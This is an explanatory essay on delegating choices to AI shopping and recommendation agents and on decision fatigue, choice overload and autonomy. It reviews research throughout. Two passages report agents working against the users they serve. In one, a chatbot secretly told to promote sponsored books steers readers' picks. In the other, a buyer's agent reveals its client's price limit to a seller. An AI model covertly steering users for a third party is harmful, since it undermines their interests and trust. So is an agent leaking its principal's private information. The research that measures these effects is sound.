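An agent can match most of a person's choices and still leave out much of what they enjoy. Suppose out of every ten films Lena picks, six are comedies, three are dramas and one is a documentary. An agent that always predicts a comedy will be right 60% of the time. One that predicts each genre as often as Lena picks it will be right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Choosing agents by their match rate would favour the one that shows her only comedies.

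Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared AI agents' choices with people's. They measured how distinctive the choices were, meaning how unpopular the chosen items were with everyone else, and how varied they were. One measure of variety is normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of a person's choices in each of k categories. H is 1 when the choices are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall into one category. H is 0.82 for Lena's own viewing and 0 for the all-comedy agent.

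In an experiment, 348 people each browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each. An AI agent then chose the same number of items. A generic version had no information about the person, while a personalised version had a 20-line summary drawn from the person's conversations with ChatGPT.

An earlier study used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users from 2007 to 2012. The agents repeatedly chose between two pages that a user had followed. This time the personalised agent knew the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between the agents and the human baseline.

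| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness, Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Distinctiveness, films, books and podcasts | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics, Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety of topics, films, books and podcasts | +0.29 | No difference |
| Psychological variety, Facebook pages | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Psychological variety, films, books and podcasts | +0.29 | −0.18 |

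Psychological variety measures whether the choices appeal to different kinds of personality or all to the same kind.

The −2.20 is by far the largest effect. If scores followed a bell curve, a person's own list would be more unusual than the generic agent's about 94 times in 100. The other results only partly support the claim in the paper's subtitle that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity. In the experiment with films, books and podcasts, generic agents made more varied choices than people did and personalised agents made more distinctive ones, so no agent reduced both.

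The Facebook study found a loss of both with personalised agents, but the effects were small and the human baseline was artificial. Because the user had followed both pages in each pair, the researchers picked one at random as the human choice. A person who had to choose between the two might also have favoured the more popular one.

Distinctive choices are also not necessarily good ones. A random selection from the 150 films was more distinctive than either the people's lists or the agents'. So the personalised agent's unusual picks may have suited people's unusual tastes, or they may just have been poor guesses. The second explanation has some support, because people who chose unusual items were generally no more likely to get unusual items from their agents. Agents were better at matching how unusual a person's choices were when they had seen that person's picks from the same catalogue,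 especially when the agents chose the whole list at once. But using these records also made the agents' choices less distinctive and less varied, as did choosing one item at a time.

Nobody asked participants whether they would have enjoyed the agents' lists. If Lena loves *Titanic*, an agent that picks it for her has chosen well, even if many other people love it too. A narrower selection matters more for books and music than for kitchen roll, because people often want variety and occasional surprises in what they read and hear. An agent that predicts each choice separately will tend to leave those out.

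### What sways an agent in a shop

What an agent buys also depends on which AI model it uses. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), AI models shopped in a mock online store that showed eight products, with instructions to choose something that would suit a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A household that switched agents could therefore end up with different products even if its own preferences stayed the same.

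The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and badges to see what affected the models' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, Claude would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. After an update, Gemini switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one.

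Badges mattered too. The researchers gave each product a score for its appeal to the model, and assumed that a product's chance of selection is

P = e^U / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

where U is the product's score. An "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score with Claude, which multiplies the odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises these to 2.9 to 9, which is a chance of about 24%. With Gemini, the same badge took a product from 10% to 43%. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances with all three models.

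A real badge may carry information, since a shop might award it to products that few customers return. These badges were random, but the models had no way to detect that. It is harder to justify passing over a slightly cheaper product when the options are otherwise identical, but GPT-4.1 did this about 9% of the time.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such influences are worth in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For six of the cues they tested, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset these cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If two coffee machines each started at €100, the weakest of the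 six cues would be offset when the machine it described reached about €102, and the strongest at about €121.

Bestseller badges sway people too, so an agent's choices should be compared with those shoppers would have made themselves. Cherep and colleagues gave the same 50 pairs of products to 17 models and to 30 people. People were 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating, while most models were around 30 to 80 points more likely to do so. People also reacted less to price and to persuasive messages than most of the better models did. The human sample was small, and only the messages had an effect on people that was statistically distinguishable from zero.

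A strong reaction to ratings can be reasonable, because someone who asks for a good kettle may well want the one with better reviews. But the models' reactions were often close to all-or-nothing. When the researchers added that the user was "on a tight budget", price dominated the choice and ratings lost most of their influence, even though a person on a tight budget would usually still pay one euro more for a much better kettle.

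These experiments mostly used models that companies have since replaced. A newer study, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), suggests that some of the problems depend on the model's reasoning effort. It compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a product's position affected their final choice mainly when the model was set to low reasoning effort. A company that saves money by running its shopping agent on a low setting may therefore be giving its users worse choices.

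Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the cases, and the largest gain was nearly 24 percentage points. Most rewrites had no detectable effect, but a seller can keep trying new ones until one works.

Even an agent without biases could raise the prices shoppers pay. In the model by Guo and colleagues, an agent that always picks the best product for its user gives full weight to differences in quality, which shoppers tend to underweight when they compare two products themselves. Sellers of better products then have less need to compete on price and may charge more. Whether shoppers gain overall depends on the products on offer.

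An agent can also have instructions from someone other than its user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose one to receive. A random fifth of the catalogue was secretly "sponsored". Among those who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, about as many as expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61% did. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance made no significant difference.

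These readers made the final choice themselves, and they seemed about as happy with it as everyone else. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were no more likely than the others to accept the researchers' offer of a dollar for their book. Once they learned about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book. The experiment shows how easily a company could decide which of several acceptable books people got, but not that the chatbot left them with books they didn't want.

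### What an agent gives away

A seller would also like to know the most a shopper is willing to pay. People who haggle try to keep this to themselves. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tests whether an agent that shops for someone reveals this maximum by accident.

In their simulation, a buyer's agent talked to a seller's agent about wireless headphones for up to four rounds. The researchers assigned each of six clients a maximum price, from $50 to $500. In some conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its client but no budget. One client was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home listening setup. In other conversations, the agent had only a maximum price and strict orders to keep it secret. A separate AI model then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's limit.

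| What the buyer's agent had | Change in the estimate for each $100 difference in the limit | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the client | $100 | $48 |
| A secret budget | $21 | $92 |

The descriptions revealed far more than the secret budgets did. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, a question an audiophile's agent would have had no reason to ask. Even when the researchers deleted all references to the client's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimates still rose by $93 for every $100. Telling an agent not to mention certain facts is therefore unlikely to help much, because its questions reflect what it knows about its client.

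No seller used these estimates to raise a price. The third model made them after the conversations had ended, and the seller's agent had instructions to be honest and not to push expensive products. The researchers set the "true" limits themselves. The experiment shows that one AI model can identify which kind of client another is acting for, but real graduate students differ from one another much more than the six invented clients do. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and sharing a model may have made it easier for them to interpret one another. The estimates were also less precise than the $100 suggests. The student's limit was $50, but the average estimate was $88.

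Still, better models won't necessarily remove one conflict. The more an agent knows about Ana, the better it can choose for her, but the more a seller can learn by talking to it. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an intermediary between the agent and the seller to hide whom the agent is acting for, which would reduce personalisation somewhat.

### Booking Ana's flight

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book her a flight to Washington for a cousin's wedding, and it finds these tickets:

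| Ticket | Price | Waiting time between flights |
|---|---|---|
| Long layover | €640 | 17 hours |
| Short layover | €760 | 2 hours |
| Direct | €900 | None |

Ana should specify whatever would make a ticket useless to her, such as landing after the wedding ceremony, because the agent can't learn the date of the wedding from her past bookings. She should also state the most she will spend, since she may have less money than last year. If she just says "cheap", the agent may treat price as the only thing that matters, as the models in Cherep and colleagues' experiment tended to do.

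The agent can work out how much she minds waiting from her past choices. Suppose she once paid €80 extra to avoid an 8-hour wait, so an hour was worth at least €10 to her. Another time she refused to pay €120 extra to avoid a 4-hour wait, so an hour was worth less than €30. The short layover saves 15 hours for €120, or €8 an hour, and she has paid more than that before. The direct flight saves another 2 hours for €140, or €70 an hour, far more than she has been willing to pay, so these two past choices are enough for the agent to pick the middle ticket.

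This works only if her past trips were like this one. If her employer paid for the first ticket, it shows little about how much of her own money she would spend. If the short layover had cost €240 more than the long one, or €16 for each hour saved, her past bookings wouldn't have shown which one she would choose.

The agent should ask Ana when a wrong guess would be worse for her than being asked. For example, a changeable version of the middle ticket costs €60 more, and the agent estimates a 30% chance that her plans are unsettled. If they are, the changeable ticket would leave her €200 better off after its higher price. If they aren't, buying it would waste €60.

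| The agent's guess | Expected loss from guessing wrong |
|---|---|
| Buy the fixed ticket | 30% × €200 = €60 |
| Buy the changeable ticket | 70% × €60 = €42 |

Even the better guess costs her €42 on average, so it is worth interrupting her for ten seconds to ask. If the agent is 95% sure that she wants a window seat, and the right seat is worth €10 to her, guessing costs her 50 cents on average, so it isn't worth asking about the seat.

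Whoever runs the agent may prefer other questions. A travel site that earns commission could have its agent ask whether Ana would like more legroom, but not whether she could fly a day earlier for less. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering, so far only with simulated shoppers. Guo and colleagues mention a theoretical study in which a platform that wants quick sales asks shoppers few questions, while one that relies on commission asks more. The extra questions help the second platform make recommendations that fit shoppers better, but prices also rise, which can cancel the benefit.

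The agent can collect fares using only the dates and airports, without telling any airline's own agent Ana's spending limit or the reason for her trip. Before comparing the tickets, it should remove labels such as "most popular". It can also compare them several times in different orders. If its choice changes with the order, it has no good reason to prefer one ticket and should show Ana both.

When the agent asks for approval, it should mention the main alternative it rejected and how the two compare. For example, it could say that this ticket costs €120 more than the cheapest but saves 15 hours of waiting. Ana can then see the extra cost and the reason for it, and correct the agent about either. She might reply that an old friend lives in the layover city and that she would love to spend 17 hours there.

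## Whether delegation relieves the effort of choosing

In the flight example, Ana reads one sentence about the ticket her agent rejected and taps to approve. Comparing the fares herself might have taken an evening. The usual argument for delegation promises more than that saved evening, and it has three premises:

1. Making many choices wears people down.
2. Delegation removes some of those choices.
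3. Nothing equally tiring replaces them.

"Wears people down" can mean at least four things:

| Idea | The claim | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of one choice | Choosing takes time and concentration | She spends 40 minutes comparing coffee machines |
| Decision fatigue | Making many decisions worsens the ones that follow | After a long grocery order, she accepts whatever pension plan the form has preselected |
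| Ego depletion | Using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next | After a day of holding her temper at work, she can't resist crisps |
| Choice overload | A larger set of options makes people less likely to choose, or less satisfied | Faced with sixty jams, she buys none |

Comparing coffee machines takes time, and saving time is reason enough to delegate a chore, even if making one choice doesn't make people worse at the next. But if the other three claims were true, delegation would be worth much more. An agent that ordered Ana's groceries would also improve her choice of pension that evening.

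### Judges before lunch

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate rose again after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fell back on the easy and safe answer of keeping the prisoner in prison.

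Critics replied that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they win parole less often at any hour. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that scheduling could also produce the effect. Suppose a hearing that ends in parole takes seven minutes, one that ends in refusal takes five, and the judge can guess the outcome from the file. With six minutes left before lunch, the judge postpones the longer case and hears the shorter one. The last decision before lunch is then a refusal, even though the judge has not become harsher. In the real hearings, decisions to grant parole did take about two minutes longer. Danziger and colleagues maintained that the effect held up against the criticism about case order, and Levav later found a weaker effect in an unpublished follow-up with other colleagues.

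Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, looked for the same pattern at a large bank. They analysed 26,501 requests to change the terms of a loan, which 30 credit officers decided in March 2016. The officers handled 46 requests a day on average and rejected about 60% of them, so Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default. They estimated how likely the officers were to approve the same typical request at different times of day:

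| Time of decision | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | 36.3% |
| 11:00–11:59 | 33.2% |
| 12:00–12:59 | 32.3% |
| 13:00–13:59 | 32.1% |
| 14:00–14:59 | 34.0% |
| 15:00–15:59 | 36.5% |
| 16:00–16:59 | 35.5% |
| 17:00 or later | 32.5% |

Officers usually had lunch between 13:00 and 15:00, so the afternoon recovery fits the idea that a break restores them. The two objections to the parole study are weaker here because software assigned the cases and the midday dip remained when Baer and Schnall accounted for how long each decision took. But the dip was only about four percentage points, far smaller than the fall in the parole hearings.

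Baer and Schnall also estimate that the bank lost $509,023 that month because officers didn't decide every request as they did before 11:00. If they had, the bank would have approved 569 more requests, and an estimated 32 more customers would have repaid. That is about $15,900 for each extra repayment, while the median loan was $3,570, so a few large loans probably account for much of the total. The estimate assumes that approval itself made customers more likely to repay. Officers may instead have approved people who seemed reliable in ways that the bank's records don't show.

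A more basic problem is that the bank recorded when officers made decisions but not when they took breaks. Some officers started work at eight and others at ten. Baer and Schnall therefore had to use time of day as a proxy for tiredness, but many other things also change over the day.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Changes in people's decisions over the day can be misleading evidence of fatigue. At 1177, a Swedish telephone service, nurses decide how urgently each caller needs care. They gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Tiredness could have made the nurses more cautious, but the mix of callers could also have changed once local clinics had closed.

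Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, got around this by comparing tired and fresh nurses at the same hour. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap between about 13:00 and 17:00, when morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and handled about four. Both groups took callers from the same queue in practically random order, so their patients should have been equally ill. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, in stretches when a nurse was taking one call after another.

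The researchers expected a tired nurse to ask fewer questions and rely more on habit, so that she would more often give her usual urgency rating for that kind of complaint, such as chest pain. They also expected her to rate calls as more urgent, since this is the safe choice when she hasn't ruled out something serious.

Earlier researchers had often decided what counted as fatigue after seeing the data, and they had interpreted both more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery as signs of it. Andersson and colleagues instead wrote a registered report, in which a journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. The full dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only the calls that allowed a fair comparison, about 2,800 to 9,600 per test.

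They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

| Comparison | Expected effect of fatigue | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late in a shift against early | More habitual ratings | 67 |
| Late in a shift against early | More urgent ratings | 22 |
| Before a break against after | More habitual ratings | 26 |
| Before a break against after | More urgent ratings | 48 |

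A Bayes factor of 22 means the data were 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the expected effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 22/23, or about 96%.

The factors depend, however, on which effects the alternative hypothesis includes. Andersson and colleagues included a very wide range, with some effects bigger than the whole urgency scale, so even a small real effect would have produced factors favouring no effect. The estimates are more informative. Tired nurses rated calls 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, with a plausible range from just below zero to about 0.15. If a fresh nurse gave her habitual rating to 50 calls in 100, a tired one would give it to about 52, with a plausible range of 48 to 55.

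So the study can't rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one in this setting very unlikely. Two of the four researchers had earlier reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day session and only 20% of the last. The nurse study was large enough that it would very likely have detected an effect half that size.

The study has other limits. The nurses were trained specialists, and software guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept their decisions steady. The researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have mistaken some paperwork for rest. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. Someone can make equally good decisions all day and still go home exhausted, and sparing people that exhaustion would be worthwhile even if their decisions didn't improve.

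Ana's evening with the pension form is unlike a parole hearing or a medical call. The evidence closest to her situation comes from German car buyers, who became more likely to accept the default options for an Audi after a series of complex choices about it. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) mentions this finding, but of the 23 studies selected for review, thirteen are about healthcare, five are about finance and none is about shopping. The buyers may have been tired, but they may also have been bored or have decided that the defaults were good enough.

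### Whether willpower runs out

Decision fatigue grew out of an older theory, ego depletion, which treats self-control as a limited supply that people use up. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. Those students later gave up on an impossible puzzle sooner than the others. In 2008, a team led by Kathleen Vohs reported that making choices also reduced later self-control. If both findings held, an agent that took over Ana's shopping would leave her with more willpower for her diet.

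Larger experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people. Some participants first had to follow a tricky rule about when to respond to the letter "e", and then everyone took a test that required them to ignore distractions. The two groups' scores differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues published another experiment with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, in which the difference was 0.06. If that difference were real, a depleted person would do worse than a rested one about 52 times in 100.

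These tasks lasted only minutes. Baer and Schnall suggest that depletion may appear only after hours of hard work, which would explain why short experiments miss it. This is reasonable, but the Swedish nurses' decisions barely changed even after more than six hours of work.

Choudhury and Saravanan note that researchers have moved away from the idea of a supply that runs out, and now attribute the effect to changes in motivation and attention. On this view, a tired person is less willing to make an effort but still able to. Ana might order kitchen roll at ten in the evening without caring which one she gets, and still concentrate on her pension form because she knows it matters. An agent that bought the kitchen roll would then save her some effort without improving her choice of pension.

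### Jam, charities and a message from Alibaba

A large number of options might be a burden even to someone who isn't tired. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it used a coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 30 options were less satisfied with it than people who chose from 6 (5.5 against 6.3 on a 7-point scale). The people with 30 options also found choosing more difficult and frustrating, though more enjoyable.

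Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) reported in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* that attempts to repeat these results with jam in a German supermarket, with chocolates and with jelly beans all failed. They also combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, in which 5,036 participants chose among options such as wines, holidays and dating partners. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect of having more options was practically zero.

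The results varied a lot around that average, so more options may help some people and hinder others. People who already know what they want tend to be happier with a larger selection. Lena can find her usual white loaf among sixty breads, and a bigger shop is more likely to stock it.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues identified four factors that affect whether people experience choice overload: how complex the options are, how hard the task is, how uncertain people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. By these criteria, Ana would be most at risk of overload if she had never owned a coffee machine and had to buy one today from models that differ in a dozen features. An agent could compare the models for her, but if she doesn't know what she wants from a coffee machine, she will also find it hard to tell the agent.

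More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave 2,248 people £2.50 each to keep or donate to real charities. Offering more charities raised donations by about £0.04, and letting people split their money among several charities raised them by £0.23. People with more charities to choose from found the decision harder and thought about it more. They were also more satisfied, though they tended to feel more regret. A preselected charity, intended to make the decision easier, changed neither the amount people gave nor their regret.

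So a choice can be harder and still leave people more satisfied, which counts against treating effort purely as a drawback. But the result may be specific to charitable giving, because people want to support causes they care about and don't need to feel personally connected to a brand of dishwasher tablets.

UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the largest experiment, which took place on the shopping sites of the Chinese company Alibaba in 2020. When a customer asked a seller about a product but didn't buy anything within five minutes, the system sent a message showing that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people saw a message. Those who saw two products were the most likely to click and to buy, and both rates fell when the message contained three or four.

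About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never began a new search. The fall was steeper for expensive products and on working days, and overload seemed less of a risk for clothes than for electronics, beauty products and food. The researchers suggest that people put off choosing because they expected to regret a wrong choice. However, the experiment measured neither regret nor effort, and a purchase benefits the seller but not necessarily the buyer.

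If overload does explain the result, the remedy is a short list, which an ordinary recommender can provide. This evidence doesn't support having an agent present one product and ask for approval, since a single product did worse than two.

### The choices that go and the tasks that come

Delegation can remove only a small share of the choices people make. Choudhury and Saravanan repeat an estimate that the average American adult makes about 35,000 decisions a day. That is one every 1.6 seconds over sixteen waking hours, so the count must include very minor choices, such as which foot to put on the stairs. An agent might take over a few dozen decisions a week, and many of those will be routine purchases like Lena's loaf, which she has never thought about.

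Using an agent also creates work, because somebody has to decide what to delegate, explain it, check the result and deal with any mistakes. Mathematical models can leave this work out. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the shopper approves or rejects the agent's choice without error or effort, whereas a real shopper like Ana has to read the description first.

Here is how the balance might look for two of her purchases, with invented numbers:

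| Minutes | Weekly groceries | One coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing it herself | 30 | 40 |
| Instructing the agent | 1 (20 minutes once, spread over 20 weeks) | 10 |
| Checking its choice | 5 | 25 |
| Putting mistakes right, on average | 4 | 5 |
| Saved by delegating | 20 | 0 |

Grocery shopping suits an agent because the same instructions apply for months and most of the checks are simple. Ana can quickly see whether the basket contains nuts. But she has to look at other coffee machines to find out whether the agent picked the best one, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She could save 25 minutes by trusting the agent, but she would risk a bad choice.

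### What happens to workload

A standard measure of mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, people rate such things as how mentally demanding it was and how frustrated they felt. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, relied on the index.

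No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people either to make their everyday choices themselves or to leave them to an AI agent, and then compared the two groups' workload. The case that agents relieve the effort of choosing therefore depends on indirect evidence from other studies.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these. In one of its experiments, 1,001 Americans did short tasks either alone or with a chatbot. The tasks ranged from adding 27 and 56 to summarising a text or writing a thank-you message. A second sample of 600 people, including 307 from the first, predicted how long such tasks would take and how much effort they would need.

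| | Without AI | With AI | Saved | Saving people predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Mental effort (out of 7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower. If the two halves counted equally, the chatbot must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. People spent 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds dealing with the answers. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a better model wouldn't change how fast people type.

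The effort scores are more encouraging for delegation than the paper's title suggests. People who had to use the chatbot reported clearly less effort than people who worked alone, even though they were hardly any quicker. In a separate experiment where participants could choose whether to use it, those who did reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). That comparison is weaker because people may ask for help when they find a task hard.

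None of these tasks required anyone to choose among options, and participants had to write a new prompt for each one. An agent with standing instructions would avoid most of the prompting, but giving it complicated instructions could still be tiring. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people who had a complex conversation with a chatbot reported a higher workload than people who had a simple one, although the researchers had made the conversation complex on purpose.

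The gap between predicted and actual savings is a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how much time a chatbot saves them. Participants expected the chatbot to save them almost a minute, but a highly intelligent human helper to save them only about 11 seconds. Using the chatbot didn't correct this expectation. In a third experiment, people who had to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The chatbot users also became less likely to agree that working alone was faster. People may therefore keep using an agent, and sincerely recommend it, even if it saves them no time.

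In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), participants compared products using either a search tool based on a language model or an ordinary search engine, and those with the AI tool decided faster. In a second experiment, everyone used the AI tool, and some participants saw highlighting on information that might be unreliable. On the task where the tool's information could be wrong, participants with highlighting took longer than they had before, while those without it did not. People may therefore decide faster with an AI tool partly because they skip checks they should make.

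In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas. Some first heard the opinions of several other people, and some heard those of a supposed AI, with or without reasons. (The AI was a researcher playing recordings.) Workload didn't differ significantly between these groups. A control group decided alone, but the paper reports no workload scores for it, so we can't tell whether advice made the decisions easier. Participants also had to answer every dilemma themselves, as they would with a recommender but not with an agent that acts on its own.

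### Watching the agent work

Supervising AI may itself be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). The workers most at risk were using several AI tools or overseeing several agents. In the opening, the researchers quote a post by an engineer who complained of being worn out every evening from managing the work, not from doing it (reproduced in beSpacific, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, 2026).

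Allwork.Space, a trade publication, adds that workers with this kind of fatigue reported 33% more decision fatigue than others. That means they felt more worn out by decisions, but it doesn't show that they decided worse, which is what Andersson and colleagues looked for in the nurses. The survey also can't show that AI was the cause, because people with heavy workloads may both use more AI and be more tired. And workers counted as having this fatigue if they had ever felt it, even once.

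The survey also found some relief. BCG, the consulting firm behind the study, says in its summary that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks and leaves time for more creative ones. A weekly grocery order is probably closer to a repetitive task than to managing six software agents. But a household that used separate agents for its groceries, travel, insurance and energy contract might have to spend time reading their messages.

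### A pilot with twenty people

*Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 71% drop in fatigue among 20 people who used AI to help choose new people to meet, including dates. Each user has a "digital twin", an AI agent that talks to other users' twins and judges who might be compatible. The system is meant to cut about 200 candidates to five, so users have far fewer profiles to look through. Participants tried it for 14 days and reported the drop in exit interviews.

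This figure is very weak evidence that delegation helped. The trial had no control group, so some of the drop may have come from the novelty of the system or from taking a break from ordinary dating apps. The participants had volunteered and received $200 each. The fatigue figure didn't come from an established scale such as the Task Load Index. Alongside delegation, participants also used a game that sent them outdoors to capture territory and an AI companion that offered emotional support. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the three.

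Participants didn't save time either. Their time on their old apps fell from 97 to 14 minutes a day, but their total time on all these platforms rose to 141 minutes a day, which added about ten hours over the two weeks. They may have enjoyed the extra time, since they spent much of it playing a game.

A better trial would randomly give some people the twins without the game or the companion, while others kept choosing from profiles themselves. It would count the minutes each group spent, including any spent instructing and checking the twins, and measure workload with the same questionnaire throughout. With only twenty people, it would probably miss any effect that wasn't large. The researchers calculated that the pilot had a 12% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

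## What delegation does to autonomy

Suppose a well-run trial found that digital twins halve the work of meeting new people. Ana might still refuse to use one because she wants to choose her friends herself. She would be objecting to a loss of autonomy, and saving her effort wouldn't resolve that objection. But "autonomy" can mean at least three things, and delegation can damage one without affecting the others.

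### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy, in the most demanding sense, is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as directed by desires and values that are in some way their own, not simply by outside forces. Frankfurt's account of wholehearted desires is an influential attempt to explain what makes a desire someone's own.

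Autonomy can also mean the skill of governing oneself, which requires abilities such as thinking rationally and controlling one's impulses. People can have this skill without using it, just as someone who can cook may still order a pizza.

Experiments often measure something else, the feeling of being in control, by asking people how free they felt. These four imaginary cases show how the three can come apart:

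| Case | Governs by own values? | Keeps the skill? | Feels in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana hands her laundry list (washing powder, stain remover) to an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she thinks about it at all |
| Lena picks a novel with the help of a chatbot that secretly promotes certain titles | Less than she thinks | Yes | Yes |
| Marek follows a navigation app for years and can't find his way without it | Yes, he still goes where he wants | No | Until his phone dies |
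| Ana chooses a pension plan carefully, then watches share prices fall | Yes | Yes | No |

Lena's case is close to the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where readers made the final choice but a hidden instruction strongly influenced it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that deciding whether to use an assistant's draft doesn't by itself give someone control over what the draft does. Ana might approve a polite letter to her landlord without noticing that it concedes she owes him money.

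Someone can also be autonomous in general but not in one part of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who may govern their lives well apart from that habit. Ana therefore loses almost no autonomy by giving up the choice of stain remover. A serious argument against delegation has to be about choices that matter more, or a very large number of small ones.

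### The argument against delegating

Such an argument might run like this:

1. People govern their lives by making choices that express their values.
2. When Ana delegates a choice, a system makes it and she doesn't.
3. So the more she delegates, the less of her life she governs.
4. Choosing well takes practice, so delegating also makes her worse at the choices she keeps.

Premise 1 is true when Ana chooses a career or a present for her mother, but her choice of stain remover expresses nothing she cares about. People govern themselves by rules as well as by single choices. Suppose Ana thinks it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, but buys the cheap ones when she is in a hurry. An agent with a standing instruction to buy free-range eggs will follow her values every week, including the weeks when she wouldn't have, so delegating this choice gives her more self-government.

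Premise 2 is literally true, since the agent picks the carton, but Ana wrote the rule. The more her instructions specify, the more of the choice remains hers. They specify nearly everything when she asks for "a dozen free-range eggs, the cheapest", but almost nothing when she says "find me something good to read".

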